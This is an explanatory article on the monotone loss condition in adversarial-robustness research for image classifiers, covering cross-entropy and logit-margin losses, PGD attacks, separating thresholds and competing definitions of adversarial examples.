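# The monotone loss condition for adversarial examples: when misclassified perturbations must have at least as much loss as safe ones

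## Adversarial perturbations, safe perturbations and surrogate losses

The monotone loss condition holds for a classifier at a given input if, among all the small changes to the input that a test allows, every change that causes a misclassification has at least as much loss as every change that does not. The condition is used in the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. Researchers find such inputs, and train models to withstand them, by searching for changes with high loss. Because loss and error are different quantities, this search works only as well as loss tracks error.

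### The classifier and the ball around an input

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten, among them cat, dog and ship. For an image x, a neural network computes one number per class, the logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

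Softmax preserves order, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Each image has a true label y, the class it belongs to.

A robustness test specifies a perturbation ball around an input x, the set of all inputs within distance ε of x in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single number in the input, so its ball is a box. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, so its ball is round. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, so each of the 3,072 colour values in an image may change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

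The test assumes that the true label stays y everywhere in the ball. This is easy to defend for tiny radii. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that 8-bit images already discard all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. The assumption is harder to defend at a radius of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) tested people on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images that their most robust network misclassified, and the people misclassified many of them too.

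For a fixed label y, the changes δ to x that lie in the ball split into two sets. The adversarial set A contains every δ in the ball for which the classifier does not predict y at x + δ, with a tie for first place counted as an error. The safe set S contains every δ in the ball for which the classifier still predicts y. If A is empty, the classifier is robust at x for this ball. If the classifier misclassifies x itself, A contains δ = 0.

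Suppose, for example, that an input consists of two numbers, ε is 1 and the norm is ℓ∞. The ball is then a square centred on x with sides of length 2. Let there be two classes, with a constant logit of 1.5 for the true class and a logit of δ₁ + δ₂ for the wrong one. The decision boundary, where the two logits are equal, is the line δ₁ + δ₂ = 1.5, which cuts off the top right corner of the square. The cut-off triangle, including the edge on the boundary, is A, and the rest of the square is S. The triangle has an area of 1/8 and the square an area of 4, so a perturbation drawn uniformly at random from the square lands in A with probability 1/32. In a real network the boundary is curved, the input has thousands of dimensions and A may consist of several separate pieces, but the ball still divides into A and S.

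### Cross-entropy and the logit margin

The 0-1 loss is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its average over a test set is the error rate, which is what a user of the classifier cares about. But the optimisation methods that train neural networks follow gradients, so they cannot use it. Over the square, the 0-1 loss is 1 on the triangle and 0 elsewhere, so its gradient is zero everywhere except on the triangle's boundary, where it does not exist. At the centre of the square, the gradient therefore does not show which corner to move towards. The same problem arises with the network's weights, because a slight change to one of them usually leaves every prediction unchanged. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) identifies the discontinuity of the 0-1 loss as the reason practitioners replace it with a smoother function,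 called a surrogate loss.

The most common surrogate is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. Dividing through by exp(z_y) shows what it depends on:

cross-entropy = −log p_y = log(1 + the sum of exp(z_j − z_y) over all wrong classes j)

Every wrong class contributes to the sum. The logit margin uses only the strongest of them:

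logit margin = (largest z_j among the wrong classes j) − z_y

A negative margin means a correct prediction and a margin of zero or more means an error, so the sign of the margin alone determines whether δ is in A or S. Attacks have used the margin since at least *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which lists seven candidate objectives for targeted attacks. Two of them are based on the gap between the largest other logit and the target's logit. Robey and colleagues use the same sign as here and call the quantity the negative margin, while *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) reverses the subtraction, so its margin is positive when the prediction is correct.

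The table gives invented logits for a picture of a cat and two perturbed versions of it. The three classes are cat, dog and ship.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, ship) | Softmax probabilities | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.408 | −1 | 0 |
| First perturbation | 1.2, 1.5, 0 | 0.377, 0.509, 0.114 | 0.975 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Second perturbation | 2, 1, 0.9 | 0.588, 0.216, 0.196 | 0.531 | −1 | 0 |

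The first perturbation raises the logit of dog above that of cat. Both surrogate losses increase, the margin crosses zero, and the 0-1 loss goes from 0 to 1. The second perturbation raises only the logit of ship, which stays in third place. Cross-entropy increases by about 30 per cent because cat loses some probability, but the margin does not change because dog is still second and the gap between its logit and cat's is the same.

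The two surrogates also differ in how well they guide a search that starts from a confident prediction. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a wrong logit is the probability of that class, and with respect to the true logit it is p_y − 1. When p_y is close to 1, all of these derivatives are close to zero. According to *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022), this vanishing gradient led Carlini and Wagner to look for replacements. The margin's derivative is 1 with respect to the strongest wrong logit and −1 with respect to the true one, so its gradient with respect to the logits does not vanish, however confident the network is.

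In ordinary training, without perturbations, replacing the 0-1 loss with a surrogate is well justified. If the surrogate never falls below the 0-1 loss, its average is an upper bound on the error rate, so lowering the average lowers the bound. Cross-entropy can fall below the 0-1 loss, as in the second row of the table, where an error has a loss of 0.975. In any error, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, about 0.693. Dividing cross-entropy by log 2 therefore makes it an upper bound on the 0-1 loss.

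### Searching the ball for high loss

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". It paired the classifier, whose output is a discrete label, with a continuous loss, and used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to find small changes to an image that made the network misclassify it. The method found adversarial examples reliably but was too slow to run inside a training loop.

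Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

They argued that one step is often enough because networks behave nearly linearly. For a linear score with n inputs and weights of average size m, this δ shifts the score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. With 3,072 inputs, weights averaging 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 9.6. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method raised one network's error rate to 89.4 per cent with ε = 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Training the same kind of network on a mixture of clean and perturbed digits cut that to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the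 same size left the error rate close to the original, at 86.2 per cent with one kind of noise and 90.4 per cent with another. Random changes mostly cancel out across the coordinates, so they seldom produce the hard cases that the gradient finds at once.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the subject the form it still has. They wrote training as a min-max problem, in which θ stands for the weights of the network, L for the loss, and the average runs over labelled examples (x, y):

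minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in the ball ]

The inner problem is the attack, which is to find the perturbation with the most loss for fixed weights. The outer problem is the defence, which is to choose weights that make this loss small. Adversarial training alternates between the two. For each batch of examples, it searches for high-loss perturbations, then updates the weights as if the perturbed inputs were the training data. Jung and Szyller (2026) still present the same formula as canonical.

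Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient ascent on the loss for the inner problem. The literature usually calls this method PGD, short for projected gradient descent, because ascending the loss is the same as descending its negative.

1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step size in the direction of the sign of its gradient.
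4. If a coordinate has left the ball, move it back to the nearest edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step for a set number of rounds.

On the square described earlier, a run with step size 0.5 might start at δ = (−0.2, 0.3), where the cross-entropy is 0.220. Both gradient signs are positive, so the first step leads to (0.3, 0.8), where the loss is 0.513. The second step leads to (0.8, 1.3), outside the square, so the projection moves it to (0.8, 1). The loss is now 0.854 and the margin is 0.3, so the run has entered A. The third step reaches the corner (1, 1), where the loss is 0.974, the highest in the square.

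A real network's loss has no such smooth slope, so the search can stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many maxima that were far apart but had very similar loss. They took this as evidence that gradient methods solve the inner problem well enough, but granted that an isolated, much higher maximum could still exist. A longer search with more restarts found more errors, lowering their MNIST network's measured accuracy from 93.2 per cent (40 steps from one starting point) to 89.3 per cent (100 steps with 20 restarts). Accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a failed search does not prove that A is empty.

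On CIFAR-10, at radius 8/255, their network correctly classified 87.3 per cent of clean images and 45.8 per cent of images under a 20-step attack. The most robust model listed for that radius in the later *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 93.6 per cent on clean images and 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that is now the standard test.

Mądry and colleagues concluded from the min-max problem that if the loss is small for every perturbation in the ball, no allowed attack can succeed. With cross-entropy this is correct, provided that "small" means below log 2. An attack relies on the converse inference, from a high loss to an error, and Robey and colleagues deny that this holds in general. Minimizing an upper bound on the 0-1 loss helps a defender, but an attacker who maximizes the bound may still leave the 0-1 loss at zero. The second perturbation in the table,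 for example, raises the loss but leaves the nearest error exactly as far away in logits as before. This raises the question of when a higher loss does mean that a perturbation is closer to an error or already causes one.

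## The monotone loss condition and its weaker forms

For a fixed classifier, input x and true label y, let ℓ(δ) be the surrogate loss at x + δ. The monotone loss condition is

ℓ(a) ≥ ℓ(s) for every a in A and every s in S

The condition compares adversarial perturbations only with safe ones. It does not rank the safe perturbations in S against each other, so one close to the decision boundary may have less loss than one far from it. The condition therefore relates high loss to error, but a rising loss need not mean that an error is getting nearer. Only the order of the losses matters, so if the condition holds for ℓ, it also holds for any increasing function of ℓ, such as 2ℓ or exp(ℓ).

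In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) state the condition in full but don't name it. They study universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many inputs, and assume a "standard loss function" for which adversarial perturbations "incur greater loss than safe perturbations". Their formula covers every pair of perturbations in the ball around one input and uses ≤, so it allows equal losses despite the word "greater". Whether the condition holds depends on both the network and the loss, although the phrase "standard loss function" suggests a property of the loss alone.

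Some definitions of robustness don't need this assumption. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, measure the probability that a network correctly classifies a random perturbation of a random input. They estimate it by sampling perturbations and counting errors, without using a surrogate loss.

### The separating threshold

A separating threshold is a number t such that every safe perturbation has loss at most t and every adversarial perturbation has loss at least t. The monotone loss condition holds exactly when such a threshold exists.

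If t exists, then ℓ(s) ≤ t ≤ ℓ(a) for every pair, so the condition holds. Conversely, suppose the condition holds and neither set is empty. Every adversarial loss is then an upper bound on the safe losses, so the safe losses have a least upper bound t. No safe loss exceeds t, and no adversarial loss falls below it, because t is the smallest upper bound. If one set is empty, any number on the correct side of the other set's losses will do.

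In the square from the previous section, where the true logit is 1.5 and the wrong logit is δ₁ + δ₂, the cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(δ₁ + δ₂ − 1.5)). It is below log 2 on the safe side of the line δ₁ + δ₂ = 1.5 and at least log 2 on the line and beyond it, so the condition holds with t = log 2.

Anyone who knows t can identify a perturbation as adversarial if its loss is above t and safe if its loss is below t. A perturbation with a loss of exactly t could be either, because the condition allows a safe and an adversarial perturbation to have equal loss. The strict version, ℓ(a) > ℓ(s) for every pair, rules this out. The square satisfies the strict version because the only perturbations with a loss of exactly log 2 lie on the line, where the logits tie, and a tie counts as an error.

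The difference matters most for a constant loss, which satisfies the weak version with t equal to the constant. This loss is the same for safe and adversarial perturbations, and its gradient is zero everywhere, so a search for the maximum may return the original input. A capped loss has a milder form of the same defect. If the cross-entropy in the square stops rising at 0.5, every adversarial perturbation has a loss of 0.5, but so do the safe ones near the line. The weak version still holds, but a search that finds the maximum can end on a safe perturbation.

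Both versions hold automatically when A or S is empty, because there are no pairs to compare. A classifier that is robust at x therefore satisfies the condition at x with any loss, and so does one that misclassifies the whole ball. A statement such as "the condition holds for 90 per cent of test images" might thus mean only that the network is robust on most of them. The informative inputs are those with both safe and adversarial perturbations. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in *VanillaBench* classifies about 18 per cent of test images correctly without an attack but incorrectly under AutoAttack, so each of these images has both kinds of perturbation.

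### One ball, many inputs and all possible outputs

The condition applies to one ball at a time, so the separating threshold may differ from one input to the next. Adding a third class to the square shows how. Let the true class be cat, with a logit of 1.5, let dog have the logit δ₁ + δ₂, and let ship have a constant logit c below 1.5. Ship never wins, so A is the same triangle as before. The cross-entropy is now

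log(1 + exp(δ₁ + δ₂ − 1.5) + exp(c − 1.5))

This still rises with δ₁ + δ₂, so the condition holds. The threshold is the loss on the line, log(2 + exp(c − 1.5)). If c is 0 around one image of a cat and 1 around another, the thresholds are 0.799 and 0.958, so a loss of 0.9 means an error for the first image and a correct prediction for the second.

Requiring a threshold for each input is a weaker condition than requiring one threshold that works for all inputs. An attacker who works on one image at a time does not need a common threshold, because the attack only compares perturbations of the same image. A common threshold is necessary for a rule that treats every input with a loss above some fixed number as an error.

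A stronger requirement, which does not depend on the network, is that for any given label, every possible list of logits that gets the label wrong has at least as much loss as every list that gets it right. A loss with this property satisfies the monotone loss condition for every network, ball and norm. The same threshold then works for all inputs with a given label, and for all labels if the loss treats all classes alike.

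Cross-entropy lacks this stronger property when there are three or more classes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with two outputs. The correct one has almost equal probabilities, and the incorrect one gives the true class a probability of almost one half, yet the correct output has the higher loss. Invented outputs like these are enough to show that the loss can fail, but a failure for a particular network requires two perturbations in the ball around one input that produce such outputs. The three-class square has no such pair.

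Other monotonicity assumptions in the literature have similar names but differ from the monotone loss condition. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) assumes that the loss never increases as y⟨w, x⟩ grows, where w is the weight vector of a two-class linear model and y is 1 or −1. This product is positive exactly when the prediction is correct, so the assumption implies the monotone loss condition for such models. It also constrains how losses compare within A and within S, which the monotone loss condition does not. This stronger assumption implies that the worst perturbation in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε shifts each coordinate i by −ε·y·sign(w_i). A loss may also be monotone in each logit separately, as cross-entropy is, but this does not imply the monotone loss condition.

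### The loss along the decision boundary

If the loss is continuous in the perturbation, the condition restricts the values the loss can take on the decision boundary. Let b be a boundary point, meaning a point of the ball with both safe and adversarial perturbations in the ball arbitrarily close to it. Let t be a separating threshold.

1. Choose a sequence of safe perturbations that converges to b. None of their losses exceeds t, so by continuity ℓ(b) ≤ t.
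2. Choose a sequence of adversarial perturbations that converges to b. None of their losses falls below t, so ℓ(b) ≥ t.
3. Therefore ℓ(b) = t. Since b could be any boundary point, the loss is the same at all of them.

A ball that contains both a safe and an adversarial perturbation also contains a boundary point, because the straight line between the two stays in the ball and must leave S somewhere. If the loss is continuous, the separating threshold must equal the loss on the boundary, so it is unique, and there is no gap between the highest safe loss and the lowest adversarial loss. The 0-1 loss is discontinuous and has such a gap, from 0 to 1.

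When the logits are continuous, the true class ties with the strongest wrong class at every boundary point. (The network may also produce ties inside A with no safe perturbation nearby, and the argument does not determine the loss there.) The logit margin meets the requirement automatically. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) defines the decision boundary for a class as the set of inputs where the class's logit margin is zero, so the margin is constant along the boundary.

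Cross-entropy on the boundary depends on the probability given to each tied class. *Persistent Classification* (2024) describes the boundary of a classifier with probability outputs as the inputs where two or more classes share the highest value. With two classes, that value must be one half, so the cross-entropy at every boundary point is log 2 (about 0.693). With three classes, that value can be anywhere from one third to one half, so the cross-entropy can be anywhere from log 2 to log 3 (about 1.099).

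Suppose that the boundary in some ball passes through one point where the logits for cat, dog and ship are 1, 1 and 0, and another where they are 1, 1 and −2. The cross-entropy is 0.862 at the first point and 0.718 at the second. By continuity, there is a safe perturbation near the first point with a loss close to 0.862 and an adversarial perturbation near the second with a loss close to 0.718. The adversarial perturbation has less loss than the safe one, so the condition fails. Cross-entropy can satisfy the condition only if the probability of the true class is constant along the boundary inside the ball. In the three-class square, it is constant only because the logits of cat and ship never change.

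A constant loss on the boundary is necessary for the monotone loss condition but not sufficient. If the ball is the interval from −1 to 1 and the network misclassifies perturbations from 0.5 upwards, the boundary is a single point, so the loss on it is constant. But a bump in the loss around −0.5 can still give some safe perturbations a higher loss than some adversarial ones.

### The maximum condition and the loss floor

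Many uses of the loss do not require the full ordering. The maximum condition requires only that, if A is not empty, some adversarial perturbation has the largest loss in the ball. A loss floor is a positive lower bound on the loss of every adversarial perturbation, and it does not restrict the loss of safe ones.

The monotone loss condition implies the maximum condition. A continuous loss attains its largest value in the ball at some perturbation m. If m is adversarial, the maximum condition holds. If m is safe, every adversarial perturbation has at least as much loss as m, so all of them attain the largest value too. A search that finds the maximum may still return m in this case. The strict version rules this out because every adversarial perturbation then has more loss than every safe one.

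The converse is false. The table shows this with four invented sets of losses for two safe perturbations, s₁ and s₂, and two adversarial ones, a₁ and a₂. The last column gives the highest floor available.

| Loss of s₁, s₂ | Loss of a₁, a₂ | Monotone loss condition | Maximum condition | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4 | 0.5, 1.3 | holds | holds | 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.9 | 0.5, 1.3 | fails | holds | 0.5 |
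| 0.2, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.3 | fails | fails | 0.5 |
| −1, −0.4 | 0, 0.3 | holds | holds | none |

In the second row, a₂ has the largest loss, so the maximum condition holds, but the monotone loss condition fails because s₂ has more loss than a₁. In the third row, s₂ has more loss than either adversarial perturbation, so even the maximum condition fails, although the floor of 0.5 still holds. Robey and colleagues construct a three-class linear classifier for which this happens with cross-entropy. The perturbation with the most loss leaves the prediction correct, while others in the same ball change it. The numbers in the last row, which could be logit margins, satisfy the monotone loss condition, but a₁ is a tie with a margin of 0, so there is no positive floor. Neither a loss floor nor the monotone loss condition therefore implies the other.

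A floor also depends on the scale of the loss, unlike an ordering. Adding 1 to every loss in the last row creates a floor of 1 without changing which perturbations a search would prefer. A floor is useful when some losses lie below it, because any perturbation with such a loss must be safe.

Unlike the maximum condition, the full ordering carries over from the ball to any subset of it, because if ℓ(a) ≥ ℓ(s) for all pairs in the ball, the same is true for all pairs in the subset. Conversely, if the maximum condition holds for every set of two perturbations, then it holds for each pair of one adversarial and one safe perturbation, which gives the full ordering. Subsets matter because an attack compares only the perturbations it has visited. Under the full ordering, if any of these is adversarial, an adversarial one has the highest loss among them. The maximum condition for the whole ball does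 not guarantee this. In the second row, for example, an attack that has visited only s₂ and a₁ keeps s₂, which has the higher loss, and discards the adversarial a₁.

This difference matters in a proof by Xu and Singh. For an image x₀ in a training batch, let C be the set of perturbations in the ball that fool the network on at least two images of the batch. CITRUS, their method of training networks to withstand universal perturbations, uses an upper bound on the largest loss at x₀ over C. Their lemma states that if C contains a perturbation that is adversarial for x₀, the largest loss over C occurs at such a perturbation. The proof first compares the largest safe and adversarial losses in the whole ball, then infers the same comparison inside C. That inference is invalid, as s₂ and a₁ show, but the pairwise ordering Xu and Singh assume implies the comparison inside C directly.

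The theorem derived from the lemma does not need the ordering. It bounds the largest loss at x₀ over C by the largest loss at x₀ over all perturbations that fool the network on at least one other image. Any perturbation that fools the network on two images fools it on at least one image other than x₀, so C is a subset of the larger set, and a maximum over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set. This holds for every loss, including one that assigns higher loss to safe perturbations than to adversarial ones.

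### A loss floor read as a separating threshold

Zhang, Huang and Xu (2019), in *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, base their theory of robustness on the assumption that for any sensible loss there is a small threshold σ such that the network correctly classifies every input with a loss of at most σ. This is equivalent to a loss floor, meaning that every misclassified input has a loss above σ.

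The paper's appendix proves that the assumption holds for common losses. For cross-entropy, it derives a threshold of log 2, the bound from the previous section. For squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal output (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest), it derives 0.25, but the true minimum for a misclassified input is 0.5. If some wrong class j has at least the probability of the true class y, the squared error is at least (1 − p_y)² + p_j² ≥ (1 − p_y)² + p_y² ≥ 0.5.

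The first lemma uses this floor to rule out errors. If the loss at the original input is at most σ₁ and changes by no more than σ − σ₁ anywhere in the ball, then every loss in the ball is at most σ and the network makes no error there. For example, if the cross-entropy loss at the original input is 0.1 and σ is 0.69, the loss can change by up to 0.59 and the lemma still rules out errors.

The formulation of the training problem, however, treats any input with a loss above σ as misclassified. This is the converse of the assumption, and it does not follow from a floor on the loss of misclassified inputs. If a network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.4 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.3 for ship, it classifies the picture correctly, but the cross-entropy is 0.916, well above log 2. A high loss would imply an error only if σ were a separating threshold.

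The same reversal affects a later lemma about what Zhang and colleagues call the energy, the integral over the ball of the length of the loss gradient. The first part of the lemma is that when the energy goes to zero, so does the number of adversarial examples. The floor supports this, because as the loss flattens out at the low value it has at the original input, almost all of the ball falls below σ. The second part is that whenever the energy decreases, the number of correctly classified points increases. They argue that with less energy, more points have a loss close to that of the original input. But a point above σ may already be correct. Suppose a network classifies ten perturbations correctly, six with losses below σ and four with losses above it. After further training, seven have losses below σ and the other three are misclassified. More losses are below the threshold than before,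 but the number of errors has risen from zero to three.

Elsewhere they use the valid reading. A diagram's caption describes the region above the threshold as one where points "cannot be guaranteed to be classified correctly". A lower bound on the loss of misclassified points supports no stronger conclusion about a point with high loss.

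## How the condition depends on what counts as adversarial

Whether the monotone loss condition holds depends on which perturbations belong to A and which to S. The literature has several definitions of an adversarial example, which assign some perturbations to different sets. The same loss can therefore satisfy the condition under one definition and fail it under another.

### Three definitions

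Let h(x) be the network's prediction at x and c(x) the true label of x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, classify definitions by what they compare with the prediction at the perturbed input, h(x + δ):

- Under the original-label definition, δ is adversarial if h(x + δ) ≠ c(x).
- Under the prediction-change definition, δ is adversarial if h(x + δ) ≠ h(x).
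- Under the error-region definition, δ is adversarial if h(x + δ) ≠ c(x + δ).

The previous sections use the original-label definition, with y = c(x). Diochnos and colleagues call it "corrupted instance" and attribute it to Mądry and colleagues, and they attribute the prediction-change definition to Szegedy and colleagues. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) calls robustness "constant-in-the-ball" under the original-label definition and "exact-in-the-ball" under the error-region definition. All three definitions are still in use, for example in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026).

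If the network classifies x correctly, then h(x) = c(x), so the original-label and prediction-change definitions agree. If the true label is the same everywhere in the ball, the original-label and error-region definitions agree.

Without these assumptions, the definitions can give very different measures of robustness. Diochnos and colleagues show this for rules that output "yes" exactly when every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists two bits, the learned rule lists the same two and 18 others, and the inputs are random strings of bits. About half of the 20 bits are 0 in a typical string, so changing the learned rule's output takes about ten flips on average. Producing an error takes only about one flip, because setting the true rule's two bits to 1 makes the correct answer "yes", while the learned rule almost always still outputs "no".

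Attacks usually compute the loss against the original label, as in Jung and Szyller's formulation. This suits the original-label definition but causes problems for the other two.

### When the network misclassifies the original input

If we lower the logit of the true class from 1.5 to −0.5 in the square from the first section and keep the wrong logit at δ₁ + δ₂, the network becomes wrong at x itself, where the wrong logit is 0. The cross-entropy is now log(1 + exp(δ₁ + δ₂ + 0.5)), which is at least log 2 at every point where the network is wrong and below log 2 everywhere else. The condition therefore holds under the original-label definition, with a separating threshold of log 2.

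Under the prediction-change definition, the adversarial perturbations are those that correct the mistake. They lie towards the bottom left corner, where the loss is 0.201, compared with 0.974 at x. Every adversarial perturbation has less loss than every safe one, which is the reverse of what the condition requires.

The conflict also arises with more than two classes. Suppose a network classifies a picture of a cat as a dog, and some perturbations in the ball change the prediction to cat. Under the original-label definition, every perturbation classified as a dog must have at least as much loss as every perturbation classified as a cat. Under the prediction-change definition, the reverse must hold. A loss can satisfy both only if it is the same at all of these perturbations.

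Such corrections are easy to find in trained networks. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, call them hypocritical examples, because someone could use them to make a poor model pass an evaluation. They searched for these examples by using projected gradient descent to minimise the cross-entropy instead of maximising it. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network rose from 94.4 to 100 per cent, and that of another, trained on data with 90 per cent noisy labels, rose from 9.8 to 100 per cent. The search is reliable because a misclassified image has a loss of at least log 2, so any perturbation that brings the loss below log 2 corrects the classification. The corrected image then has less loss than the misclassified original, so the condition fails at that image under the prediction-change definition.

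One way to avoid the problem is to define adversarial examples only for inputs that the network classifies correctly, as Tao and colleagues and Mu and Lim do. Another is to compute the loss against the network's prediction h(x) instead of the label y. In the modified square, this loss is log(1 + exp(−δ₁ − δ₂ − 0.5)), which is above log 2 exactly where the prediction changes, so the condition holds again.

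### When the true label changes inside the ball

In the original square, the true logit is 1.5 and the two classes are now cat and dog. The network predicts cat below the line δ₁ + δ₂ = 1.5. Suppose the picture itself becomes a dog slightly earlier, at the line δ₁ + δ₂ = 1. The table shows three perturbations, with the loss computed against the original label, cat.

| Perturbation | Picture shows | Prediction | Loss | Original-label definition | Error-region definition |
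|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | cat | cat | 0.201 | safe | safe |
| (0.6, 0.6) | dog | cat | 0.554 | safe | adversarial |
| (0.9, 0.9) | dog | dog | 0.854 | adversarial | safe |

The condition still holds under the original-label definition but fails under the error-region definition, because the correct prediction in the last row has more loss than the error in the second row. The maximum condition also fails under the error-region definition, because the highest loss in the square is at the corner (1, 1), where the network correctly predicts a dog. A search for high loss would pass through the strip of errors and end at this correct prediction.

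The result is similar if the picture changes later than the prediction, say at δ₁ + δ₂ = 1.8. The errors lie between 1.5 and 1.8, and the correct predictions beyond 1.8 still have more loss than these errors. If the two lines coincide, the network makes no errors in the square, so the condition holds vacuously under the error-region definition.

Computing the loss against the label of the perturbed image would restore the ordering in this two-class example. But this requires the true label at every point the search visits, and a data set contains labels only for the original images. Gourdeau calls this the main disadvantage of exact-in-the-ball robustness.

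A different disadvantage of the original-label definition is that even a perfect classifier can have adversarial perturbations. Gourdeau's clearest example is parity, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s in a chosen set of bits is odd or even. Flipping any bit in the set changes the correct answer, so the true rule fails the robustness test at every input. On uniformly random inputs, a classifier that always outputs the same label fails only half the time. Under the error-region definition, the true rule has no adversarial perturbations.

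*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) describes perturbations that change what an image shows but not the prediction, as in the second row of the table. For *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tried to produce such images from MNIST digits and asked people to label them. An attempt counted as successful if more than 70 per cent of the labellers agreed on a new digit. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, 21 per cent of automated and 26 per cent of manual attempts succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37 and 88 per cent.

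They then tested a network certified on 87 per cent of test digits at radius 0.4. For these digits, no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction from the original label, so A is empty under the original-label definition and the condition holds vacuously. But the network agreed with the human labels on only 60 per cent of the automated images and 12 per cent of the manual ones. Many of the certified balls therefore contain adversarial perturbations under the error-region definition.

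### Whether small balls cross real class boundaries

A common reply is that the balls in standard tests are too small for the true label to change. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The smallest such distance in CIFAR-10 is 0.212, almost seven times the usual radius of 0.031. In MNIST it is 0.737, against a radius of 0.1. Yang and colleagues also prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every input correctly and keeps that label throughout the ball of radius r around that input.

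At these distances, balls around images from different classes do not overlap, so the original-label definition never requires two labels for the same point. This does not guarantee that every point in a ball still shows its original class. That guarantee also requires assuming that any image people would assign to another class is about as far away as the nearest image of that class in the data set. The assumption fails on MNIST. Balls of radius 0.3 do not overlap, because twice the radius is 0.6, which is less than 0.737, but Tramèr and colleagues found label changes inside them. They note that people can label many images that would never appear in the data.

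Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only the images in the data sets, so conclusions about the underlying distribution depend on those images being representative.

The reply also depends on the data set. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes of 0.27 in a sample of CIFAR-10 but only 0.07 in GTS, which has 43 classes. Half of 0.07 is 0.035, barely more than 8/255 (about 0.031).

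*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* provides direct evidence from a human study on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack fooled the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and the study counted 727 of these perturbed images as no longer fitting their original label. In 39 per cent of the 727, most participants chose the same wrong class as the network. These images resemble the last row of the table because the loss against the original label is high but the prediction matches what people see.

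The study was small, with three members of the research team and GPT-4 as labellers. Its estimate of about 7 per cent of test images could be too low, because AutoAttack searches for network errors, not for changes in what people see. On this evidence, "rarely" is a fair description of CIFAR-10, but 7 per cent is large compared with the gaps between leading networks. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also questions the assumption that changes of 8/255 never alter the perceived class, and one of its examples is an attack that changes a house into a road.

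### Perturbation sets that depend on the input

If a fixed ball is too large for some inputs, one remedy is to choose the radius from the data. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, base the choice on the margin rate, the probability that an input lies within distance r of the decision boundary of the most accurate classifier. If this probability is at most 1 per cent, the robust error of the most accurate classifier and the ordinary error of the most robust classifier are each within one percentage point of the lowest possible.

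A slightly larger radius can remove this agreement. Suppose the data consist of two equally likely inputs, a cat and a dog, less than r apart. A classifier that labels both correctly fails the robustness test at both, because the ball of radius r around each input contains the other. A classifier that always predicts cat fails only at the dog, so it does better on the robustness objective even though it is wrong half the time.

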